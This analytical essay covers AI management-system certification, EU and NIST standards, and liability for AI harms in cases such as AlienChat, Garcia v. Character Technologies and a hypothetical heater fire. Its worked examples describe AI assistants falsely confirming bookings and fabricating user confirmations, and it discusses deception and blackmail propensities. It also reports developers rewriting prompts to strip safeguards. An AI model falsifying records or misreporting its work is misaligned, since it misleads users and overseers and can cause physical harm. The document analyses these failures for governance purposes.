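The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which means the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI work, not a piece of software. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must state which ones it uses and explain why it left out the others.

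The standard sets no limit on how often an AI system may lie, discriminate or ignore an instruction. The organisation decides which risks to accept, and an auditor checks whether that decision followed the process the standard requires. Two companies whose assistants behave very differently can therefore both pass.

A company seeking certification hires a certifier, because ISO does not issue certificates. A national accreditation body checks that the certifier is competent. BSI (2026), a British certifier, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Sensiba, an American firm, reports that the US body examined its certification policies and procedures and how well it carried them out. The certifier's auditors usually read the company's documents first, then return to interview staff and sample records. A certificate lasts three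 years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) obtained a certificate in November 2024. According to AWS, it covers four services, including Amazon Bedrock, and the first surveillance audit a year later ended with "no findings", meaning that the auditors found no departures from the standard. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several companies. The certificate concerns how Amazon manages the service, so the audit result is not a finding about the models.

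Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025, describing it as independent validation that the company had a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks. This description is fair because it refers to the framework. Anthropic also lists the certificate among its credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. The company has since released several generations of Claude. A management-system certificate carries over from one generation to the next as long as the company keeps passing its audits, which do not require anyone to test the new model for deception.

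### European standards for high-risk systems

In the EU, following a standard can have a direct legal benefit. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into technical specifications, known as harmonised standards. The request covers ten areas, including data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not help write the drafts.

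Once the European Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption of conformity moves the burden of proof to the authorities. Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement. If the maker of the recruitment tool followed a standard on logging, a regulator would have to presume that its logs were adequate but could still object that the tool ranked women lower.

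Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so a claim to meet a harmonised standard may rest only on the provider's judgement. The claim still carries the presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for the standards and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules.

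In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work by skipping the final formal vote on a draft if the enquiry, an earlier consultation of national members, had a positive result. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the enquiry can be addressed only in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore give companies a legal presumption even though it contains a flaw that someone had already pointed out.

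The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it was adopted on 12 July 2026 and cited in the Official Journal on 14 October. A week later, the Parliament's note described the rest as still under development. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to national members for enquiry in May, as did a cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), which is forecast to be published in January 2027. So in December 2026 a provider can obtain the presumption of conformity for its quality management, but has no cited standard to rely on for its system's accuracy or robustness.

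On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make sure the bodies writing EU AI standards work more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### What EN 18286 asks of a provider

The new standard, EN 18286, gives the companies it covers a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) makes the larger claim that the standard "changes everything". The Commission had wanted a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001's goals and definitions did not match the Article 17 requirement. The enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), reuses several clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 but defines quality as meeting regulatory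 requirements, whereas an ordinary quality standard also considers what customers expect.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the draft covers an organisation, but its requirements relate much more closely to the behaviour of particular systems. For each system, the provider must write test plans that suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, including misuse arising from interaction with other AI systems. The plans must include numerical limits or another verifiable measure for accepting the results, and describe the test conditions so that someone else can reproduce them. The provider must finish validating the system before it goes on the market. For systems that recruit or manage workers, the draft's guidance calls it essential to consult workers and their representatives about which effects to investigate.

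The provider chooses the limits. The software firm might require that changing only the name on a CV move an applicant by more than five places in at most 2% of cases. A competitor might allow 10%. Both could satisfy the quality-management standard, although the competitor might have trouble defending its limit under the Act's rules on risk management and data. Conformity with EN 18286 alone would not distinguish the two tools, so an auditor who wants to know how they behave has to read the test reports.

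The draft also covers parts from other companies. The provider must have procedures to ensure that these parts meet its requirements, decide how to verify them and keep records of the results. This applies to models accessed through an API as well as purchased databases. The draft recommends that providers tell their suppliers about matters such as acceptance procedures and the disclosure of vulnerabilities, but it cannot oblige a model company to respond.

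### NIST's framework

NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" concerns the organisation, and the other three mostly concern particular systems. An organisation maps the setting in which people will use a system, measures the risks and then decides what to do about them.

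Some of its advice is directly relevant to the difference between a model and a system. It recommends measuring a system's performance in conditions similar to those in which people will use it, and monitoring pre-trained models as part of the system's regular maintenance. A software firm that followed this advice would retest its tool after its supplier updated the model.

But the framework sets no pass mark, and NIST does not certify anyone against it. A company that says it follows the framework is describing its own practice. The claim becomes useful once the company reports the measurements the framework recommends and the conditions under which it made them.

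In early 2026, NIST asked companies and researchers how to secure AI agents and began an initiative on standards for them, including how an agent should identify itself and prove what it has permission to do. Standards for identity and permissions would help a website decide whether to accept an agent's request, but they would provide little evidence about whether the agent does what its user intended, because an agent with valid credentials can still delete the wrong files.

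### Few standards for models

ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard whose terms other AI standards use, defines a machine learning model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data. Its example is the straight line y = θ₀ + θ₁x. Training determines the two unknown parameters from data, and the resulting model might be y = 3 + 7x. A large language model fits the same definition but has billions of parameters. The standard defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set.

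These definitions do not seem to separate the two fully, because the standard also defines a prediction as the primary output of an AI *system*. A model is therefore something that generates a system's output. This hardly matters for the straight line, since the software around it may only display the number. In a chatbot, however, a filter may replace the model's answer before the user sees it, and then the definition does not make clear whether a tester has measured the model's output or the system's.

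The draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of a machine learning model from ISO/IEC 22989 and its definition of an AI system from the AI Act. Its definition of a provider mentions general-purpose AI models, which the draft does not define. This omission causes little trouble in a standard about systems, but it would be a problem in one about models.

NIST AI 800-1 is guidance specifically for models. Its second public draft, from January 2025, covers the misuse of foundation models capable of helping with serious attacks, such as those using biological weapons or malicious software. The draft recommends that developers forecast how people might misuse a planned model, protect the weights from theft, measure the risk before release and look for misuse afterwards. A developer that follows this guidance should know a good deal about how its model could help an attacker, but it might still know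 little about the model's alignment, such as whether the model lies to ordinary customers without being instructed to.

In January 2026 NIST also published a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to run automated benchmark tests of language models and report the results. Guidance like this could make published scores easier to compare, but it does not determine which scores are good enough.

In the EU, Article 40 would also give general-purpose models a presumption of conformity if they met a relevant standard, but no such standard exists, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code of Practice first. The European Parliament's note points out that the Code cannot give companies the same presumption.

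Waiting to set a standard is defensible, since tests of models' propensities are still changing quickly and a standard could lock in a poor method for years. But the delay burdens companies that build on these models. Even a software firm with a documented quality system has no certified statement about the model, its most important component, to include in that system.

### How a part's certificate supports a whole car's

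The car industry has dealt with a similar division between parts and products for decades. In the EU, a manufacturer must get approval for a type of car before selling it, and many of the car's parts, such as tyres and headlamps, have their own approvals.

A tyre marked 91V, for example, can carry 615 kg at up to 240 km/h under the conditions of its rating. Suppose a car has a top speed of 210 km/h and a maximum rear-axle load of 1,200 kg. Two of these tyres can carry 1,230 kg, so the car manufacturer can use them without repeating the tyre company's endurance tests. It still has to test the brakes on the finished car, because stopping distance depends on the tyres, the brakes and the car's weight together.

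The car manufacturer can rely on the tyre's approval because the limits are marked on the tyre and the approval number identifies one design. If the tyre company changes the design in a way that affects the approval, it must go back to the authority. The authority also checks that the factory is still making the approved design. If a part works properly only in combination with others, its certificate lists the restrictions on its use.

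A comparable certificate for a model would have to identify the exact version of the weights and the test conditions, including the system prompt, tools, filters, languages and conversation length. The draft of EN 18286 already contains some of the provisions needed to use such a certificate. It recommends linking each version of a system to the versions of the models inside it, and requires providers to review the consequences of planned and unintended changes. The European Commission notes that a high-risk system may need a new conformity assessment if a change amounts to a substantial modification.

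The certificate would also need rules for retesting. New weights should normally require the full set of tests again, since even light fine-tuning can change a model's propensities. If the system provider changed the system prompt or added a tool, the model's certificate could stay valid for the original conditions, but the provider would have to repeat the tests that the change might affect. The certificate would be useless if a supplier updated its model without changing the version number.

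A single load rating covers a whole range of cars because a tyre that can carry 615 kg can also carry 500 kg, but nobody has found a similar rule for a model's honesty or obedience. A model that reports its mistakes in long, complicated tasks may hide them in short ones, and adding a harmless tool may change its behaviour unexpectedly. In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face intrusion, attacks were so much rarer with the company's product scaffolding and prompt that a certificate based on either configuration would have been badly wrong about the other.

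The Carnegie Endowment (2024) compared AI standards with those in more established sectors and concluded that the gap would be hard to fill. Precise standards are difficult to write for a technology this new and complex, and the AI Act also covers harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, which are harder to specify than physical ones.

A narrower certificate still seems feasible. It could state that a particular version of a model, with a given prompt and set of tools, falsely reported finishing a task in 0.4% of 2,000 test conversations. The software firm could use that figure to choose between suppliers, then run the same test on its finished product. If the product's rate was 5%, the firm would have good reason to examine its prompt and tools before the weights. The model's certificate would save some work and help locate faults, but it would not replace testing the whole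 system.

### A certificate in answer to a question about deception

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI assistant that books appointments, and asks the vendor whether the assistant ever deceives patients. The vendor sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in reply.

The hospital should first check the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only the vendor's older products or one of its offices. If the scope includes the assistant, the hospital knows that an outside auditor found a working process for managing AI risks. Someone at the vendor is responsible for those risks, and there should be a procedure for handling complaints. This is useful information about a supplier, especially a small one.

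A management-system certificate does not show whether a vendor's AI assistant deceives users. The vendor may never have identified deception as a risk, or it may have measured the assistant's false statements, decided that the rate was acceptable and recorded the decision properly. The international rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, require them to stop clients from using a management-system mark in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

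The certificate is still useful to the hospital, because a vendor with a working management system should have a written risk assessment for the assistant. The hospital can ask to see the part about misleading patients, along with the latest test results and the name of whoever approved them. If the assessment has no such part, the hospital learns more from that omission than from the certificate.

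The hospital could also ask for a test of the assistant as patients will use it, with the vendor's prompt and a copy of the booking software. In each of 1,000 conversations, the booking software returns an error, and the simulated patient asks whether the appointment is confirmed. Suppose the assistant says yes in 12 of them. The measured rate is 1.2%, and the true rate for conversations like these is probably between 0.7% and 2.1%. If 5,000 real bookings fail each year and patients ask the same question, about 60 patients a year would turn up for appointments that do not exist.

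Some of those 12 answers may be mistakes rather than deception. The assistant had received the error message, which gave it the information it needed to answer correctly, but it may have misread it. The vendor could investigate by examining the logs and any written reasoning, and by testing whether clearer error messages eliminate the false confirmations. The hospital may care less about the difference, since a patient with a false confirmation misses treatment either way.

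The result applies only to this version of the assistant and this kind of failure. It would not show whether the assistant invents medical advice or hides that it has shared a patient's data, which would need separate tests. The hospital should also use the contract to require the vendor to repeat the test before changing the underlying model, because the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can remain valid through such a change.

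## Liability: app makers, model makers and component makers

In a liability case, a court starts from the harm and works back through the companies that built the product to find who shaped the cause. It need not decide in advance whether the model, the system or the company matters most, and it may find that two companies contributed. The court looks at prompts, settings, logs and design choices. Training compute hardly comes up, although it matters a great deal under the AI Act and the frontier laws.

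### AlienChat and its system prompt

In May 2023 two developers in Shanghai began work on AlienChat, an app that offered young people AI companions for intimacy and emotional support. They connected the app to overseas language models instead of training their own, without the security assessment and registration that Chinese rules require (Zhang, 2026, *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*). Police arrested them in April 2024 after a user complained. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, including 24,000 who paid, and had taken more than 3.6 million yuan (about $520,000) in membership fees.

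In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both of producing obscene materials for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months.

The defence attributed the capacity for explicit output to the model. Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, told the South China Morning Post (*Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*, 2026) that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies, and that technical experts had testified in support of this. Zhou said the client had edited the prompt to make the companion more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that the users had steered the conversations towards sex.

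The evidence against the developers was nearly all about the system:

- The system prompt permitted sexually explicit replies and, as Zhang reports, told the model that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law".
- The app ranked characters by popularity and rewarded the people who wrote them.
- A review mechanism checked the characters' background stories, but did not check in any substance what users typed or what the model replied.
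- In a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users, examiners classed 3,618 as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users.

In the sample, the obscene share was 29%, and 94% of users had received some obscene content, so it is hard to blame a few determined people. The sample is weaker evidence about the prompt's effect, because the examiners did not compare AlienChat with the same models running under a neutral prompt. The defence would have had a strong case if the neutral version had produced obscene replies in 25% of similar conversations, whereas a figure of 2% would have meant that the prompt explained nearly all of the obscene replies.

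Zhou asked the appeal court for experiments to establish whether identical prompts would necessarily lead to pornographic content. "Necessarily" is too strict a test, since a prompt can make a behaviour many times more frequent without making it certain in any one conversation. Measuring how often the prompts led to such content would have been fairer to both sides, but it would have required the 2023 versions of the models, which their makers may have retired.

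The prompt also did a second job as evidence. The first-instance court read its wording as proof of what the developers intended, and an offence committed for profit depends on intent. A model's weights would rarely show a judge anything of the kind. A prompt is written in ordinary language, by a person, for a purpose, and this one was very frank. (Zhou said it included a line telling the model to expect explicit sexual content.)

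Sun and colleagues treat the case as a dispute over the boundary between model and system. They reach the same result as the court, because the developers changed the system's behaviour by adding components to a model they left unmodified. They think clear definitions are useful mainly for distinguishing between harms that come from deployment choices and harms that come from latent capabilities or propensities. They also write that the court faulted the system's developer rather than the underlying model. This may read too much into the judgment, because the companies that made the models were not on trial and the court had no need to clear them. If a developer encourages a model to produce explicit content and the model readily does so, both can be causes of the harm.

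China's Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, hold whoever provides a generative AI service responsible as the producer of its content. The court relied on this rule and found that the developers had played a decisive role in producing the chats. The Measures also count a company that offers a model through an API as a provider, so the same rule could apply to a model company that offered its service to the public in China.

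### The appeal, and a second conviction

The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal in January 2026, adjourned it to consider calling experts, and heard it again in May. On 3 December it upheld both sentences but changed the offence from producing obscene materials to producing and disseminating them, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026).

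The authorities had disagreed about that label from the start. Police detained one developer for producing, prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating, and the indictment charged only disseminating, which the first court changed back to producing. The label matters because a producer is the source of the content, while someone who disseminates it may be passing on another's work. The first court had accepted that one-to-one chats lacked the features of dissemination, so the appeal court apparently took a wider view of that offence, while still holding the developers liable as producers. The first accounts of the verdict, including 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026), came from a defendant's family and from Zhou. They give the outcome without the court's reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges accepted any of the expert evidence about the models.

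Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued that the developers only supplied a tool and at most helped users generate pornography. Yan questioned punishing the developers as helpers when nobody had prosecuted the users.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument in another case that became public in autumn 2026. Six people, led by a former AI programmer at a large games company, had built a service on an existing model, rewritten its system prompt to defeat its safeguards, and added character cards and an image generator. The service produced more than 370,000 still images and earned about $24,000. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court held that users acted within a technical framework the defendants had built, so the defendants had substantive control over the output and their conduct was a direct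 cause of it. They received sentences of between three years and one month and three years and ten months, and none appealed, as 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports.

"Substantive control" is a more useful test than asking where a capacity lies, because it focuses on what each party could have changed. An app developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, while a user can only type into the box provided. One of the Yuyao judges said that before the defendants altered the model, it was a general tool with its own safety filters, not a criminal instrument. The test would have been harder to apply if the model had come without safeguards, because its maker would also have had some control over the outcome.

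Both courts also described the developers as having "trained" the AI to produce obscene content. The developers had rewritten a prompt, which is not training in the technical sense. The loose wording caused no problem in a criminal trial about the developers' own conduct, but it could put a company in the wrong category under a law that gives separate duties to those who modify models.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

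The leading American case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide at 14 after long use of the app.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss. At this stage an American judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would make a valid legal claim. She therefore did not decide whether the app had harmed anyone.

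Character Technologies argued that strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless, covers tangible goods, not software. The judge rejected that argument, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes. The judge treated the Character.AI app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in its design, such as the alleged failure to check users' ages or to let them exclude indecent content, but not where the claims concerned ideas or expression within the app. The judge linked the harmful conversations to the app's design by reasoning that they "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

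That line falls close to, but not exactly on, the boundary between the model and the system. Age checks and content controls are parts of a system, and a tester can confirm that they are missing without studying the weights. The characters' words came from the model and look much more like expression. A propensity is harder to classify. If a model tends to keep a distressed teenager talking, a plaintiff might call the tendency a design defect because training produced it, and a defendant might call it a pattern in the app's speech. Character Technologies also argued that the Constitution protects the characters' words as speech. Conway was not prepared to accept that at so early a stage and left the question open.

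MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) lists wrongful death, negligence and product liability among the claims that survived. The judge dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, left the case.

### Google as a possible component maker

American courts generally hold a component's maker liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into the product and the integration caused the defect. Google, which did not run the app, argued that Garcia had alleged neither that the app contained proprietary Google parts nor that Google had substantially participated in integrating them.

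Conway let the claim proceed based on several allegations, which Goldman sets out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its design, that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and that the app depended on Google's computing infrastructure. Google denied all this, and a spokesperson told Law360, for *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it.

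Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the infrastructure behind the app. The ruling supports only the narrower claim that a plaintiff who proves similar facts against a supplier may be able to win, and the facts alleged were unusual. The founders had developed the technology at Google before they left, and Google later licensed it and hired them back. A company that sells API access to thousands of firms takes no comparable part in designing their apps. A plaintiff seeking to hold such a company liable as a component maker would probably have to show that the model itself was defective, which would require evidence of how it behaved in other products or in the supplier's own tests.

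That evidence might have emerged in Garcia's case, which moved into discovery after the ruling. In discovery, as AI Laws explains, each side must hand over its evidence. But on 7 January 2026 a court filing disclosed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. They also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the app was defective, whether a defect contributed to Sewell's death, or whether Google had made a component.

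### Suits against companies that make both

In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, after whom California named its 2026 chatbot law, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that November, four of them over deaths. OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the model inside it, so these plaintiffs do not need a theory of component liability. They can allege faults in both the model's training and the app in the same complaint, and leave OpenAI to determine which was responsible.

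In their complaint, the Raines blame both the behaviour of the model, GPT-4o, which they say flattered and encouraged their son, and features of the product, such as its memory of past conversations. They allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content and that the company never ended a conversation. If this is right, the system's logs would show that one part of the product had detected the danger while another part kept responding to him.

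OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 reply to the court, the company said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. Both sides can cite the same logs, since more than 100 referrals and 377 flags are consistent with either account. A better test of the design would be how often the product responded well across many users in similar danger, including in conversations as long as this one, but only OpenAI has the data for that test.

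The estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced the son's delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so no on-screen warning or term of service could have protected her. The estate also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had approved the model's release. As Garcia did with Google, the estate is suing a company that does not run the app but allegedly contributed to what went into it.

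California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, concerns a harm that involved no customer. The state alleges that the intrusion into Hugging Face in July was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI built the models, set up the tests and ran the machines, so no other company in the supply chain could share the blame. Product liability would fit badly, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never sold. The state's allegation is about OpenAI's conduct, and whether the attack was foreseeable will depend a good deal on what its staff knew from the alerts in June. OpenAI's own account and METR's investigation describe those alerts, so the state has more to start from than a bereaved family usually has. No court has yet ruled on the case.

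### The EU Product Liability Directive

American judges have had little legislation to help them decide whether an app is a product. EU lawmakers settled the question in Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 directive. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write them into national law. An app released earlier stays under the old rules, although an update that changes it substantially may count as a new release.

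A person claiming under the Directive must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, a court considers how the product could foreseeably be used, how it works with other products, and any ability it has to keep learning after release.

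The Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and its recitals name AI systems as an example. A component is any item, tangible or not, that is integrated into a product or connected to it. The term also covers a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and a model behind an API fits this description well. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker. The Directive has no separate category for AI models because its existing categories already cover them.

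Some other rules matter particularly for AI:

- A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. The test concerns changes in performance, purpose and risk. A firm whose fine-tuning falls far below the AI Act's one-third rule could still meet it.
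- Free and open-source software that someone supplies outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is responsible for its defects.
- No company can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

The Directive entitles individuals to compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to private property and data. Its recitals rule out discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. An applicant whom the recruitment tool unfairly ranked last therefore cannot claim compensation under the Directive for that ranking.

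A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, might have helped that applicant. In fault-based claims, it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a company's fault and its AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the applicant must rely on national liability law and the rules against discrimination.

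Information is not a product either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because a health column in it mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a court would have to separate a fault in the software from the content of its answer, roughly as Judge Conway did. The claimant could reasonably argue that the software was defective, since the Directive treats AI systems as software and a model generates its answers instead of reprinting someone's column. This problem does not arise when software causes harm by acting on the world instead of by giving information.

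### A heater left on overnight

A hypothetical Dutch firm with 12 employees releases a home-assistant app in March 2027. The app controls lights and appliances using an American company's model, accessed through an API. The firm's prompt instructs the model to get the user's confirmation before running a heater for more than four hours. In June the supplier updates the model. Two weeks later, a customer asks the app to keep the spare room warm. The model skips the confirmation step, records that the customer confirmed, and leaves an old electric heater on until morning. A fire damages the room and burns her hand.

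She can sue the app firm as the manufacturer of the product and the model company as the maker of a component. If the American company has an authorised representative or an importer in the EU, she can sue them as well. She could also sue the heater's manufacturer, but under the 1985 rules, because the heater went on sale years earlier.

To obtain evidence from the defendants, she first has to present enough to make her claim plausible. The fire report and the app's record of the heater's running time should be sufficient. The court can then order each defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. The Directive doesn't list specific documents, but for these two companies the order would probably cover the following.

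| Company | Evidence it would probably have to disclose | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| App firm | The prompt and its earlier versions, logs from that night, tests before release and after the update, similar complaints | The fault came from the model |
| Model company | The version history, its tests for false reports by the model before and after the update, similar reports from other customers | The fault came from the app's design |

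A claimant needs to sue both the app firm and its supplier to be sure of seeing both firms' tests, because the app firm cannot hand over tests that its supplier never gave it.

The logs come first, because they establish what happened. They show her request, the instruction to the heater, the entry recording a confirmation, and no message in which the app asked for one. They do not show whether this was a freak event or a tendency, or which company's work produced it. For that, an expert could replay the request 1,000 times under each combination of model version and prompt, and count how often the model records a confirmation that nobody gave. The results might look like this:

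| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| The firm's prompt | 0.4% | 6% |

With the firm's prompt, the update multiplied the failure rate by 15. If the other conditions of the test match those of that night, there is about a 93% chance, or (6 − 0.4) / 6, that this failure would not have happened without the update. But with a plain prompt, the update made almost no difference. Perhaps the firm had also instructed the model not to bother users with too many questions, and the new version gives that instruction more weight than the old one did. The firm could then blame the update, and the model maker could blame the firm's prompt, both citing the same table.

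The customer does not have to settle their argument. An app that invents a confirmation and leaves a heater on is very likely less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the app firm is liable for the whole product, including parts it bought. The firm cannot defend itself by saying that the app was sound in March. Under the Directive, an update is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consented to a third party supplying it, and a firm that builds on a model it knows will change has probably consented.

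The model company has a better defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that contains the component, and the system prompt is part of the app's design. The firm would reply that its prompt had worked for months, and that a model that falsifies a record under an ordinary instruction to be brief is defective in any product. The model company's defence would be much weaker if its own tests had shown a rise in false reports before the update went out. If it refused an order to disclose those tests, the court would presume that the model was defective unless the company proved otherwise.

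Two further presumptions could help claimants who have little evidence. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure and the claimant shows that the defect, the link or both are likely. According to the recitals, a claimant does not have to explain an AI system's inner workings to benefit from this second presumption. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

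The weak point is that the evidence may never have been recorded. A company must disclose only the evidence it has at its disposal, and the AI Act's logging rules would not normally apply to an ordinary home assistant because it is not a high-risk system. A firm that kept no logs would have nothing to hand over about that night. The customer could still rely on the presumptions, but the expert would have no exact request to replay, and the firm would find it harder to shift the loss to its supplier. The supplier might also have deleted the old version of the model, in which case the first column of the results would be empty.

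If the court holds both companies liable, the customer can collect the full amount from either. The one that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law, and the comparison of prompts and versions would affect the outcome only at this stage. The Directive protects small suppliers of software components by letting them agree with the company that buys the component that it will not pursue them for such a share. Here the small company is the buyer, so its position depends on the API terms it accepted.

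## Arguments for regulating the model, the system or the company

Legislators have to assign duties before anyone is hurt, and often before anyone knows how the harm will happen, while a court dividing blame after a fire or a death can first compare prompts and model versions. Legislators can attach the duties to a trained model, to the system or use around it, or to everything a large developer does.

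### One developer, thousands of products

The main argument for regulating models is that a model company can fix faults that most of the firms it supplies can only work around. It may supply thousands of firms, and if its model tends to report unfinished work as finished, all of them inherit the fault. The model company can test for the fault before release, retrain the model once for everybody, and withhold it if retraining fails.

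Rules aimed at the most compute-intensive models also have administrative advantages. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they automatically spare smaller developers, who cannot afford to train such models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that when capabilities grew mainly with scale, regulators could track chips and energy to see who was training what, and could roughly predict the result. Kaplan's account of how little compute most Claude models needed suggests that this advantage has shrunk.

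The argument is strongest for alignment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make this point in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, although they would rather regulate companies. They expect any tendency to deceive to arise during training, and users have little ability to detect it. Users may even be its victims, and it makes little sense to give someone a legal duty to stop an AI system from blackmailing them.

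### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The best-known case against relying on the model comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their argument is mainly about misuse and has four steps:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email is an ordinary email that links to a malicious page.
2. An attacker can keep that context from the model by asking only for the email and building the page elsewhere.
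3. The model cannot tell the attacker's request from a marketer's, so it has to help both or refuse both.
4. The main defences therefore belong outside the model, where the attack arrives. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is hard to fault when harmful and harmless requests look the same. If 10,000 people ask in the same words for an email about an urgent deadline, and 10 of them are criminals, the model can stop the 10 only by refusing the other 9,990 as well. A propagandist can likewise ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for a few kinds of content that are a problem however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material.

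The second step of the argument, that the model lacks context, has weakened since 2024 because people now give whole tasks to agents. An agent that chooses the victims, writes the email and builds the fake login page has the context that a model writing only the email lacks. An attacker can still divide the work among several accounts, but then has to do more of it by hand.

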